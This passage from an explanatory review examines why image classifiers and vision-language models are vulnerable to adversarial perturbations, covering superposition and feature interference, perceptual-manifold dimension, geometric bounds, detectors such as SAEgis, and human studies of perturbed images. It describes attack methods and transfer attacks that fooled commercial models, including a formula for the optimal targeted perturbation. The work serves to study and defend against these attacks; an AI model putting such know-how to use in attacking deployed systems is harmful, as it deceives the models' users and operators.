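A trunk at full strength would move it by the same amount. Shifts with random signs would move it by only about 0.03. An ordinary photograph might strongly activate ten of the 1,000 features, at a strength of 0.5 each. Their combined interference would typically be about 0.16, which a bias of −0.3 would usually remove.

Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 1,000 features placed at random in that space would come close to this example.

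Such a network resembles the short-sighted mushroom picker. It does respond to trunks, but many other things in the picture also slightly affect its response.

The gain depends on how one limits the attacker. The 1,000 shifts have a combined Euclidean norm of 0.32, and putting all of that into the trunk feature would move the readout by only 0.32. The best mixture with the same norm moves it by 1.05. It raises the trunk feature by about 0.1 and changes each of the others by about 0.01, so the trunk feature still changes the most. This might help explain why some perturbations look like noise with faint traces of the target.

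But the attacker in this example changes features directly, while a real one can only change pixels. The size of the pixel change needed to move a thousand features at once depends on the layers between pixels and features, which the toy model leaves out.

### Varying the overlap

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains, but noted that someone could defend a "superposition maximalist stance".

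Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, come close to defending this claim. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, from always to one time in ten. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, an active feature pushes its partner's readout below zero, and ReLU then sets it to zero.

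Making the features rarer also changes the test inputs, so the comparison varies two things at once. Gorton and Lewis argue that the difference in inputs should, if anything, make the networks with more superposition look safer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task instead. Each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and must then pick the class with the most evidence. The researchers can recompute the right answer for any altered input, so they can tell whether the network's answer is wrong.

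When a toy network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial input succeeded. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight. Some of that drop is probably because choosing among eight classes is harder than choosing between two.

They also derived which change to the input best turns class $s$ into class $t$. If $W_e$ maps inputs to the compressed vector and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which the network reads off the two classes, the best change is

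$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

Suppose an ostrich has the direction (1, 0) and an elephant (0, 1). An attack that makes an ostrich look like an elephant then pushes along (−1, 1). If horses have the direction (0.7, 0.7), their overlap with the push is 0, and the attack leaves the evidence for horses unchanged. If their direction is instead (0.7, −0.7), the overlap is −1.4, and the attack also removes evidence for horses, which seems arbitrary to anyone who can't see how the network arranges its classes.

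Perturbations from projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. The tests that change the amount of overlap are better evidence than this similarity, because the network is linear and a gradient search on it would go in roughly this direction whether or not the classes overlapped.

### Why the same perturbation would work on two networks

Two networks that place horses differently need different perturbations, so on this account an attack transfers when networks arrange their features in the same way. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that the arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training toy networks from different random starts on three kinds of data:

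| Which classes' evidence occurs together | Similarity of arrangement (6 classes) | Transfer (7 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbors in a ring of all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Gupta and colleagues had to assume that two networks respond alike to altered inputs. In the toy networks, this similarity comes from correlations in ordinary data, which supplies an explanation their argument lacked. Internet photographs contain many such correlations, and these are much the same for every company that trains on the photographs.

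The account allows for wide transfer without alien features, but Stevinson and colleagues haven't shown that it holds for large models. For image classifiers, they report how similar the class arrangements were across training runs, but not how well attacks transferred. The arrangements were very similar for networks trained only on small datasets. But a network pretrained on 14 million images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 spread the ten classes out evenly, in a different order each time. If strong models generally do this, the shared arrangement that makes attacks transfer must lie somewhere other than their final class directions.

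### Classifiers with a narrow last layer

To test whether the same mechanism operates in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each class, they compared how much a perturbation pushed toward that class with how much the class's direction overlapped with the attack. They left out the true class and the class the attack produced, because those two would match in any case. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship".

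These are the results for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap of classes | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap of classes predicts the form of the attack very well when the layer is narrow, but it doesn't predict whether the attack succeeds. Cutting the overlap to a fifth of its original level left the network about as easy to fool. Under attack, it kept 15% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 20% before the cut.

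Stevinson and colleagues use the last column to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures did improve with more dimensions. But it is also evidence that overlap among the final classes is not the main reason these networks are fragile. They acknowledge that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

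Most of the damage from interference could still occur in earlier layers, where features have no labels and are much harder to identify. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the analysis of deep networks only correlates attacks with overlap at the output and doesn't apply the theory to features recovered from earlier layers.

### What adversarial training changes

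If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should reduce superposition. It did in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, but the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less fragile than others. The dip for opposite pairs is consistent with this.

For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the classifier ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they estimated them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's vectors by combining a few items from a large dictionary, and the items serve as the estimated features. The more robust the ResNet, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed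 its vectors. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

A robust network's vectors might be easier to reconstruct simply because they represent less about each picture, however their features are arranged. Elimadi (2026) proposes something similar in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*: adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, and superposition falls because fewer features remain. The abandoned features also had more interference on average than the ones the network kept. On this view, the fragile features are there first and losing them partly causes the drop in overlap, so the alien-features reading also predicts that drop.

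The reduction isn't universal either. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count a layer's effective features from how a sparse autoencoder's activity is divided. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activity, the count and the amount of superposition in a layer of $N$ neurons are

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

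Four features with equal shares of the activity give $F=4$. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2.

By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making networks more robust. This happened on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity, while superposition fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to learn ImageNet, which is hard for a network of that size, so the two sets of results may not conflict. But the increases on simple tasks contradict the rule that less superposition always means more robustness, at least if $\psi$ measures the right thing. It counts features but doesn't measure the angles between them, and a network could add features while arranging them in a way that is less vulnerable to attack.

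A better test would reduce the overlap directly without changing the rest of training. Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to do that in a real network. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a method for language models that forces features to be nearly at right angles to each other without hurting performance on a particular task. It leaves open whether this would also make a model harder to attack.

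### Features inside attacked encoders

If attacks exploit interference, they should slightly disturb many features, including ones unrelated to the target. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in an ordinary ResNet-18. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on unaltered pictures to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under a weaker, single-step attack. They don't give a count for random noise of the same strength, so part of the increase could come from the pictures being unusual.

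In an exploratory study, Stevinson and colleagues tested a CLIP encoder on 10,000 photographs and successfully attacked copies of them, with a perturbation budget of about 5/255. They replaced the encoder's vectors with an autoencoder's reconstructions, one layer at a time. If the attack depended on something outside the autoencoder's dictionary, the replacement should have undone it. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% in the earlier layers they tested and to 11% in the last, where the replacement also lowered accuracy on the originals by 14 points. So the attack seems to work mostly through features that the encoder also uses for ordinary pictures. But the dictionary had 49,152 items for 768 dimensions, and a dictionary that large may be able to reconstruct almost any vector.

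The M-Attack pictures that fooled commercial models leave a similar trace. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that selects the autoencoder features that are more active on attacked pictures than on clean ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM, SAEgis needed at least 128 of these features to detect attacks reliably. The paper concludes that attacks show up in many features jointly. This is consistent with interference, but it may also be that different targets activate different features, so a detector needs many of them to cover all the attacks. The autoencoder reconstructed attacked pictures about as accurately as clean ones, which agrees with the CLIP result.

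SAEgis also worked well in the encoder's first block, even on M-Attack images with features chosen using an older attack. At the layer that connects vision to language, detection got much worse when the attack changed. The early features probably respond to a fine texture that different attacks share. That texture would make an attack detectable, but it might not be what misleads the model.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that normally quiet features in vision-language models also become active without any optimized perturbation, in response to misleading text in a picture or a photograph that is naturally hard to classify.

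### Whether the stored features are ones people use

The toy model's results don't depend on what its features represent. If we relabeled the trunk feature as a camera texture that no person has ever noticed, the equations, the vulnerability and the transfer rates would stay the same. Interference therefore means that fragility alone is not evidence of alien features, but it gives no evidence that the model shares its features with people.

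That evidence has to come from looking at the features themselves. Pach et al. (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used a large user study to build a measure of whether a feature responds to one recognizable thing. Features from sparse autoencoders scored much higher on it than single neurons. Changing such features in CLIP's encoder also changed what the VLM LLaVA wrote, so LLaVA does use them. CLIP therefore probably has many features that people can recognize, but an attack could exploit features that people can't.

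Researchers could check this by taking the features that change most in the altered ostrich image and showing people the ordinary photographs that activate each one. If the interference account is right, people should be able to name most of the features, and many of the names should have nothing to do with elephants. If people mostly found no common theme in each feature's photographs, that would favor the alien-features reading, although an autoencoder that had split the features badly would produce the same result.

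## Measuring how much of image space a network calls a cat

Another approach ignores the features inside a network and asks which images the network would accept as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues took it in their paper on "exponential misalignment", their term for the mismatch between the images that networks and people accept. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to it. If $p_c(x)$ is the network's confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold, the manifold is

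$$\{x : p_c(x)\ge\tau\}$$

Each possible CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and the cat manifold is a region of that cube. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this region spreads through so much of the cube that any picture, including a photograph of a dog, lies very close to it.

### Sampling the region from noise

Nobody can list all the images in such a region, so they sampled it. They started from random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and used the gradient to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until it passed the threshold. The search had no perturbation budget, so it could move any distance from the starting noise.

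They repeated this up to a million times and measured how many directions the resulting images spread out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

With two directions of equal variance, the ratio is 2. With variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

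| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by a standard CIFAR-10 network for one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Accepted by CLIP for a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 |
| Photographs of the same kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 |

The "exponential" in the paper's title comes from how volume usually grows with the number of dimensions. If each direction had ten distinguishable settings, there would be 10¹⁰ possible images in 10 dimensions and 10³⁰⁶⁰ in 3,060 dimensions.

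The sampled images all look like noise to a person, including the ones that CLIP matches to a bedroom. CLIP also matches a similarly vast set of noise images to the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg".

### Smaller regions in more robust networks

If the size of these regions causes the vulnerability, networks that resist attacks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, which ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of pictures they classify correctly under strong attacks. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

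A few samples also looked like animals. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognizable dog and horse, from classes with ratios of about 300. At 43%, where the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, every sample looked like noise. The researchers seem to have judged for themselves which samples were recognizable, but the pattern is striking because the search started from noise and did not reward natural-looking images.

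Even so, the main directions in which the most robust networks' regions spread matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

### Earlier arguments from high dimension

Earlier researchers who blamed high dimension for adversarial images mostly meant the dimension of the data or of the whole image space. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a gradient search still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

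They proved that this isn't a peculiarity of neural networks. If any classifier gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. So a set of errors can be near almost everything while containing almost nothing.

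*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applied similar reasoning to real pictures. If a network misclassifies 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 picture made by adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the error region has a flat boundary, then that boundary is 2.33$\sigma$ from the picture. A typical noisy copy is about 55$\sigma$ from it. In one example, this flat-boundary model predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the actual distance was 0.159. In another, it predicted 0.246, and the actual distance was 0.189. The predictions are roughly right, and they require no assumption about which features the network uses.

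Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved bounds for any classifier on the whole cube of images. For at least one class, the chance that a random picture is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of an error is at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where $U_c$ is the highest density of the class's pictures relative to uniform noise. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a distance of up to 1.74, and at that distance the bound guarantees something only if $U_c$ is below about two billion. Photographs are far more concentrated than that. If cat pictures merely avoided 1% of the range of every pixel value, their density would already be at least 10¹³ times that of noise. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the distribution of the data, and not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of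 vulnerability.

Estimates from real images support the same conclusion. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that such limits can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimated that the geometry of CIFAR-10 would allow an imperfect classifier to reach more than 93% robustness at 8/255. They didn't build such a classifier, but people presumably come close to that robustness. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) adds that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in regions of small volume, as photographs seem to be.

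So high dimension alone doesn't make a network fragile, and an explanation must also cover how the network classifies the images that lie between photographs. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasizes how many directions lead away from the photographs when these occupy only a few dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues go further and measure how the network classifies the images in that surrounding space. Unlike the dimension of the image space, the dimension of a perceptual manifold can change with training.

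A network may be fragile even if it has learned no concepts. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric argument to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about cats.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with closeness, Salvatore and colleagues model the manifold as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a cube with $D$ dimensions. They place both the center of the ellipsoid and the starting image at random in the cube. The average squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is then roughly

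$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\Big(\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}\Big)^2,\qquad R_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}r_i^2}$$

where the $r_i$ are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The left-hand term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The other term is the distance by which the image sticks out beyond the ellipsoid in the directions where it does have extent.

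To get numbers from the formula, we have to choose the ellipsoid's axes. Suppose the ellipsoid varies as much as random noise in each of its directions, which roughly fits the variances measured for standard networks. Its effective radius is then $\sqrt{(d+2)/12}$, which is 1 for $d=10$ and about 16 for $d=3060$. Between these two values of $d$, the squared distance falls from about 510 to about 46.

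The measured distances also fell as dimension rose, from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds toward zero for the highest. The distances are upper bounds, since a gradient search may not find the nearest accepted image. Searches that started from photographs instead of noise covered slightly shorter distances.

The usual budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most $3072\times(8/255)^2$, or about 3. The model's squared distance of 46 is fifteen times that, so the model as it stands reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why an attacker can reach the manifold within this budget.

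Nearly all of the squared distance of 46 comes from placing the center at random. A region that fills most of the cube is more plausibly centered near mid-grey, and placing the center there reduces the squared distance to about 1, which is within the budget. Whether the model implies closeness therefore depends on where we assume the center is.

### The images that people would accept

The comparison with people has a more serious problem. Salvatore and colleagues searched for every kind of image that the network classified as a cat, but they used only photographs to represent what people would call a cat. People also recognize cats in drawings, in faded images and through static.

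Anyone who recognizes a cat in a photograph will still recognize it after a tiny change to any one of the 3,072 values, so strictly speaking the human region has all 3,072 dimensions too. The same is true of any network whose confidence changes smoothly, because an image a little above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. It is more useful to measure how far an image can move in each direction before the answer changes.

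The participation ratio takes distance into account, so faint noise would hardly change it, but larger changes would. Suppose we shrink each cat photograph to a quarter of its area, put it in the middle of the picture and fill the rest with random noise. Most people would still say that the picture shows a cat. If the cat takes up 768 values and the noise 2,304, and the photographs have a typical amount of contrast spread evenly over ten directions, the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 230, or to about 1,000 if the noise consists of pure black and pure white values.

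An informal online review of the paper raises the same objection. The reviewer surrounded images with strong noise and reports about 250 dimensions for people, as many as Salvatore and colleagues found for the most robust networks. The gap between those networks and people may therefore be much smaller than it looks, or may not exist.

The figure of 10 for the photographs themselves seems sound, although an earlier paper with two of the same authors gives a much higher one. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a participation ratio of about 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, and also reports that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance. By the formula above, the second figure limits the ratio to at most 98/0.81, or about 121, so the 260 probably reflects an error or a different calculation.

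Networks still confidently classify noise in which a person would see nothing, but given these caveats, the ratio of 3,060 to 10 isn't a fair measure of the mismatch.

### How the starting point affects the network's figure

Every value in a random noise image varies independently, so the noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If the search only has to move a short way before the network classifies the image as a cat, the final images keep nearly all of that variation. A participation ratio near 3,060 may then mainly mean that every noise image is close to some image the network classifies as a cat. The method itself produces part of the measured link between dimension and distance, because both depend on how far the search moves.

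The online review repeats the procedure starting from plain colors instead of noise and reports a participation ratio of about 3. Three numbers define a plain color, so this figure also seems to reflect the starting images more than the network. The review is brief and labeled an early version, but its result is easy to understand and should be easy to check.

Being close to every image doesn't require much volume either. The images a computer can store, with whole-number values from 0 to 255, are separate points with no dimension, yet a random sample of them would have a participation ratio near 3,072. Another example is the set of all images on the far side of a flat boundary at a distance of 3 from mid-grey. This set has full dimension and is close to every typical noise image, but it contains only about one noise image in 10²⁵. Salvatore and colleagues inferred volume from their measurement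 of dimension.

Fort and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on the spread of the final images. They took a random flat slice through a training picture and searched only that slice for an image that the network assigned to another class with at least 50% confidence. In three dimensions, a random line usually meets a random plane but not another random line. Similarly, a slice with few dimensions will usually hit a region only if the region has many. Slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach every CIFAR-10 class, so by this measure each class's region had more than 3,000 dimensions.

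That supports the claim that the regions are large in some sense. But the method measures how large a region looks from the starting picture, and a region of the same size looks larger when it is closer, so the method doesn't fully separate size from distance.

### Whether lower dimension means closer to people

The trend across the 18 networks may be partly due to the confidence threshold. In the ImageNet tests, a network accepted an image if it was at least 80% confident. Standard networks are often more than 85% confident in their correct answers, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. The CIFAR-10 threshold was also above the usual confidence of robust networks. These thresholds therefore exclude many photographs that a robust network classifies correctly, which could make its region look smaller. Setting the threshold relative to each network's confidence on real photographs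 would show how much of the trend remains.

Distance is also nearly the same thing as robustness, because a network is robust only if photographs lie some way from the regions of other classes. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional regions. A stronger test would train networks to have them and then attack those networks.

In the 2022 paper, Fort and colleagues found a trend in the other direction. Wider networks and networks with more training data had higher-dimensional regions, and higher dimension was associated with better accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded pictures. Both trends can hold because resistance to random damage differs from resistance to attacks. But networks trained on randomly shuffled labels had lower-dimensional regions than networks trained on the real labels. A network that has memorized random labels doesn't share people's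 concept of a cat, so low dimension alone isn't a sign of agreement with people.

### The gibberish prompt

CLIP accepts an image for a prompt if the similarity between their embeddings exceeds a chosen threshold. The text encoder produces an embedding for any string of letters, even a meaningless one. If small pixel changes can move the image embedding almost anywhere, a search starting from noise will find images that CLIP accepts for a meaningless string, just as it finds images that CLIP accepts for "a photo of a bedroom".

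On this interpretation, the result shows how easily changes to pixels move CLIP's embeddings, not that CLIP's concept of a bedroom is enormous. The result would then fit the artifact reading at least as well as the alien-features reading, because the noise images needn't contain any pattern that CLIP uses to recognize real bedrooms. It also depends on the threshold, since a low enough one would count nearly every image as a match for every prompt.

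Researchers could raise the threshold to the similarity that real bedroom photographs reach, and beyond. If the set for "bedroom" stayed large while the gibberish set shrank, the size of the "bedroom" set would at least partly reflect the concept. If both shrank together, the measurement would mostly reflect the threshold and the encoder's sensitivity.

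## People shown the same perturbed images

Salvatore and colleagues used photographs as a proxy for what people would accept as a cat and did not test any people. Other researchers have tested people on images made to fool networks. In several experiments, people were slightly biased toward the network's wrong answer, although with enough time they nearly always recognized what a perturbed photograph showed.

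### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, expected that perturbations that fool many networks were most likely to affect people, so they computed each one using ten ImageNet classifiers at once. They also put a blurring filter in front of the classifiers, because human vision is sharp only near the center of gaze and fine detail toward the edge of a picture would not affect a person.

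The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to label it. The pairs of labels were cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which made a small effect of the perturbation easier to detect.

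The perturbation budget was 32/255, twice the usual limit in attacks on VLMs, and people could see the perturbation. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped versions changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the originals succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

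People also made more errors with the original perturbations than with the upside-down versions. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers later reported that the error rate in these data was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower with the original perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of classes.

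A higher error rate could just mean that the perturbation hid something useful, such as the outline of a dog's ear. The upside-down control doesn't fully rule this out, because the flipped perturbation no longer falls on the ear. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 8.9% with the control and 13.5% with the original perturbation. They accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original result.

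Elsayed and colleagues ran a better test of this. They took a picture of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed it toward "cat" or "dog", and made people choose between those two answers. The perturbation budget was even larger, at 40/255, but hiding parts of the airplane gives no reason to prefer either answer. People still chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. This preference was statistically significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

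So these perturbations pushed people in the same direction as networks. That is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial perturbations use only features alien to people, at least for perturbations that are large and work on many networks.

### Which omelet looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. Their online participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. The perturbations came from six ImageNet classifiers and changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Each person made 96 such choices, plus eight with an obvious answer to check their attention.

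The table uses cats and trucks as examples, but the experiments covered several classes. The lean is the number of percentage points above 50%, averaged over the four budgets and shown with its 95% confidence interval.

| The two versions of one photograph | Question | People | Lean toward the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat pushed toward "cat", and the same cat pushed away from "cat" | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 |
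| Another object pushed toward "cat", and the same object with the perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object pushed toward "cat", and the same object pushed toward "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 |

Perturbing a cat picture toward "cat" might only sharpen it, which would explain the top row without any feature specific to cats. A mirrored perturbation is as strong as the original but may be harder to see on that photograph. People found the unmirrored versions more distorted, but a further control indicated that they weren't choosing images based on distortion.

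The bottom row is the most convincing because participants saw the same pair under two different questions, and their choices shifted with the question. Someone who always picked the sharper or the noisier version would have picked the same one both times. However, this kind of question is odd to ask about two omelets, and people may have understood it in different ways.

Even at a perturbation budget of 2/255, people leaned toward the network's answer, choosing it on 52% of trials in the experiment with two target classes. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

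A lean of two percentage points is too small to detect in any one person. If the 96 trials were split equally among the budgets, each participant made 24 choices at 2/255, and the lean amounts to about half a choice. But the 389 participants together made about 9,300 such choices, and guessing would rarely shift the overall percentage by more than one point. The effect therefore seems real, although this study and the one with brief viewing come from overlapping teams, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

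### A lean and a changed percept

In a separate test, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed pictures. Participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255, so the results above don't mean that people saw a cat.

A simple model shows how both results can hold. Suppose a person's impression of how much more cat-like one version is than the other varies from trial to trial on a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of $m$. The person picks the network's answer whenever the impression is above zero, which happens with probability

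$$P=\Phi(m)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. A 52% rate corresponds to an $m$ of about 0.05. The network's 85.3% corresponds to about 1.05, or roughly twenty times as much. (A network gives the same answer every time, so in its case the spread comes from differences between pictures.)

Suppose the person sees one picture of an ostrich and has to say whether it shows an ostrich or an elephant. In an ordinary photograph, the evidence might favor the ostrich by 3 on the same scale, so the person answers wrongly 0.13% of the time. A perturbation that shifts the evidence by 0.05 raises this to 0.16%. A shift that can be detected over thousands of forced choices therefore makes practically no difference to what anyone would say the picture shows.

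When people in a forced choice lean toward the network's answer, this is evidence about features, because it shows that human vision picks up something in the perturbation that shifts their choices the same way. A change in what people see would be evidence about robustness. The altered ostrich image changed what nineteen models described, but it caused no comparable change in what these participants saw. Their results fit the possibility that people and networks respond to some of the same fine patterns, but that people give those patterns almost no weight.

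### What it would take to fool a person

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, object to the claim that people have adversarial examples too. They apply the usual definition of a targeted attack to people, so a change within a small size limit would have to make someone give a wrong answer chosen beforehand. For networks, such changes exist for almost any image and any target answer, and they think a convincing case for people would need to be just as general. This excludes ambiguous drawings and visual illusions, which depend on particular images.

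Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test that could change their minds. People would see a perturbed photograph of bananas at the center of their gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". No pixel value could change by more than 1% of its range, or about 2.5/255. With a perturbation this small, ResNet-50, a common classifier, labels the photograph "African crocodile". They conjecture that no perturbation within this limit would make people choose "crocodile", but grant that, strictly speaking, nobody knows.

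Elsayed and colleagues' experiment falls far short of this standard. It used a perturbation budget nearly thirteen times as large and pairs of similar classes, and people were right only about 75% of the time on the unaltered pictures. The images also extended well beyond the center of gaze. The smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used were within the 1% limit, but they shifted people's preferences between two versions of a picture without making people misname it.

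The crocodile test would also be hard for commercial models if the attacker had no access to their weights. VISTA, for example, mostly failed at 4/255. Researchers can only attack people with perturbations made on another system, so commercial models under transfer attacks are a better comparison than ResNet-50 under a direct attack.

People are still much harder to fool than the models. O-Attack usually steered models to its target at a budget of 16/255, at which people rarely misclassified single pictures. The perturbations aren't matched, however, because O-Attack is a newer method that searches using CLIP, while the human experiments used perturbations made with classifiers.

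### Guessing what a network would answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. In one version, they instead asked people to label the images themselves. The eight online experiments had about 1,800 participants in total and no strict time limit.

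Five of the eight experiments used abstract patterns or images resembling television static, which a network had confidently labeled as things like a bagel or a robin. The other three used altered versions of recognizable things: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with strange textures.

Zhou and Firestone mainly report how many participants did better than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that this measure can make weak agreement look strong. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing would produce one match on average, and Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, 45% of participants guessing at random would also count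 as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments of this kind matched the network on half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
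| Television static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

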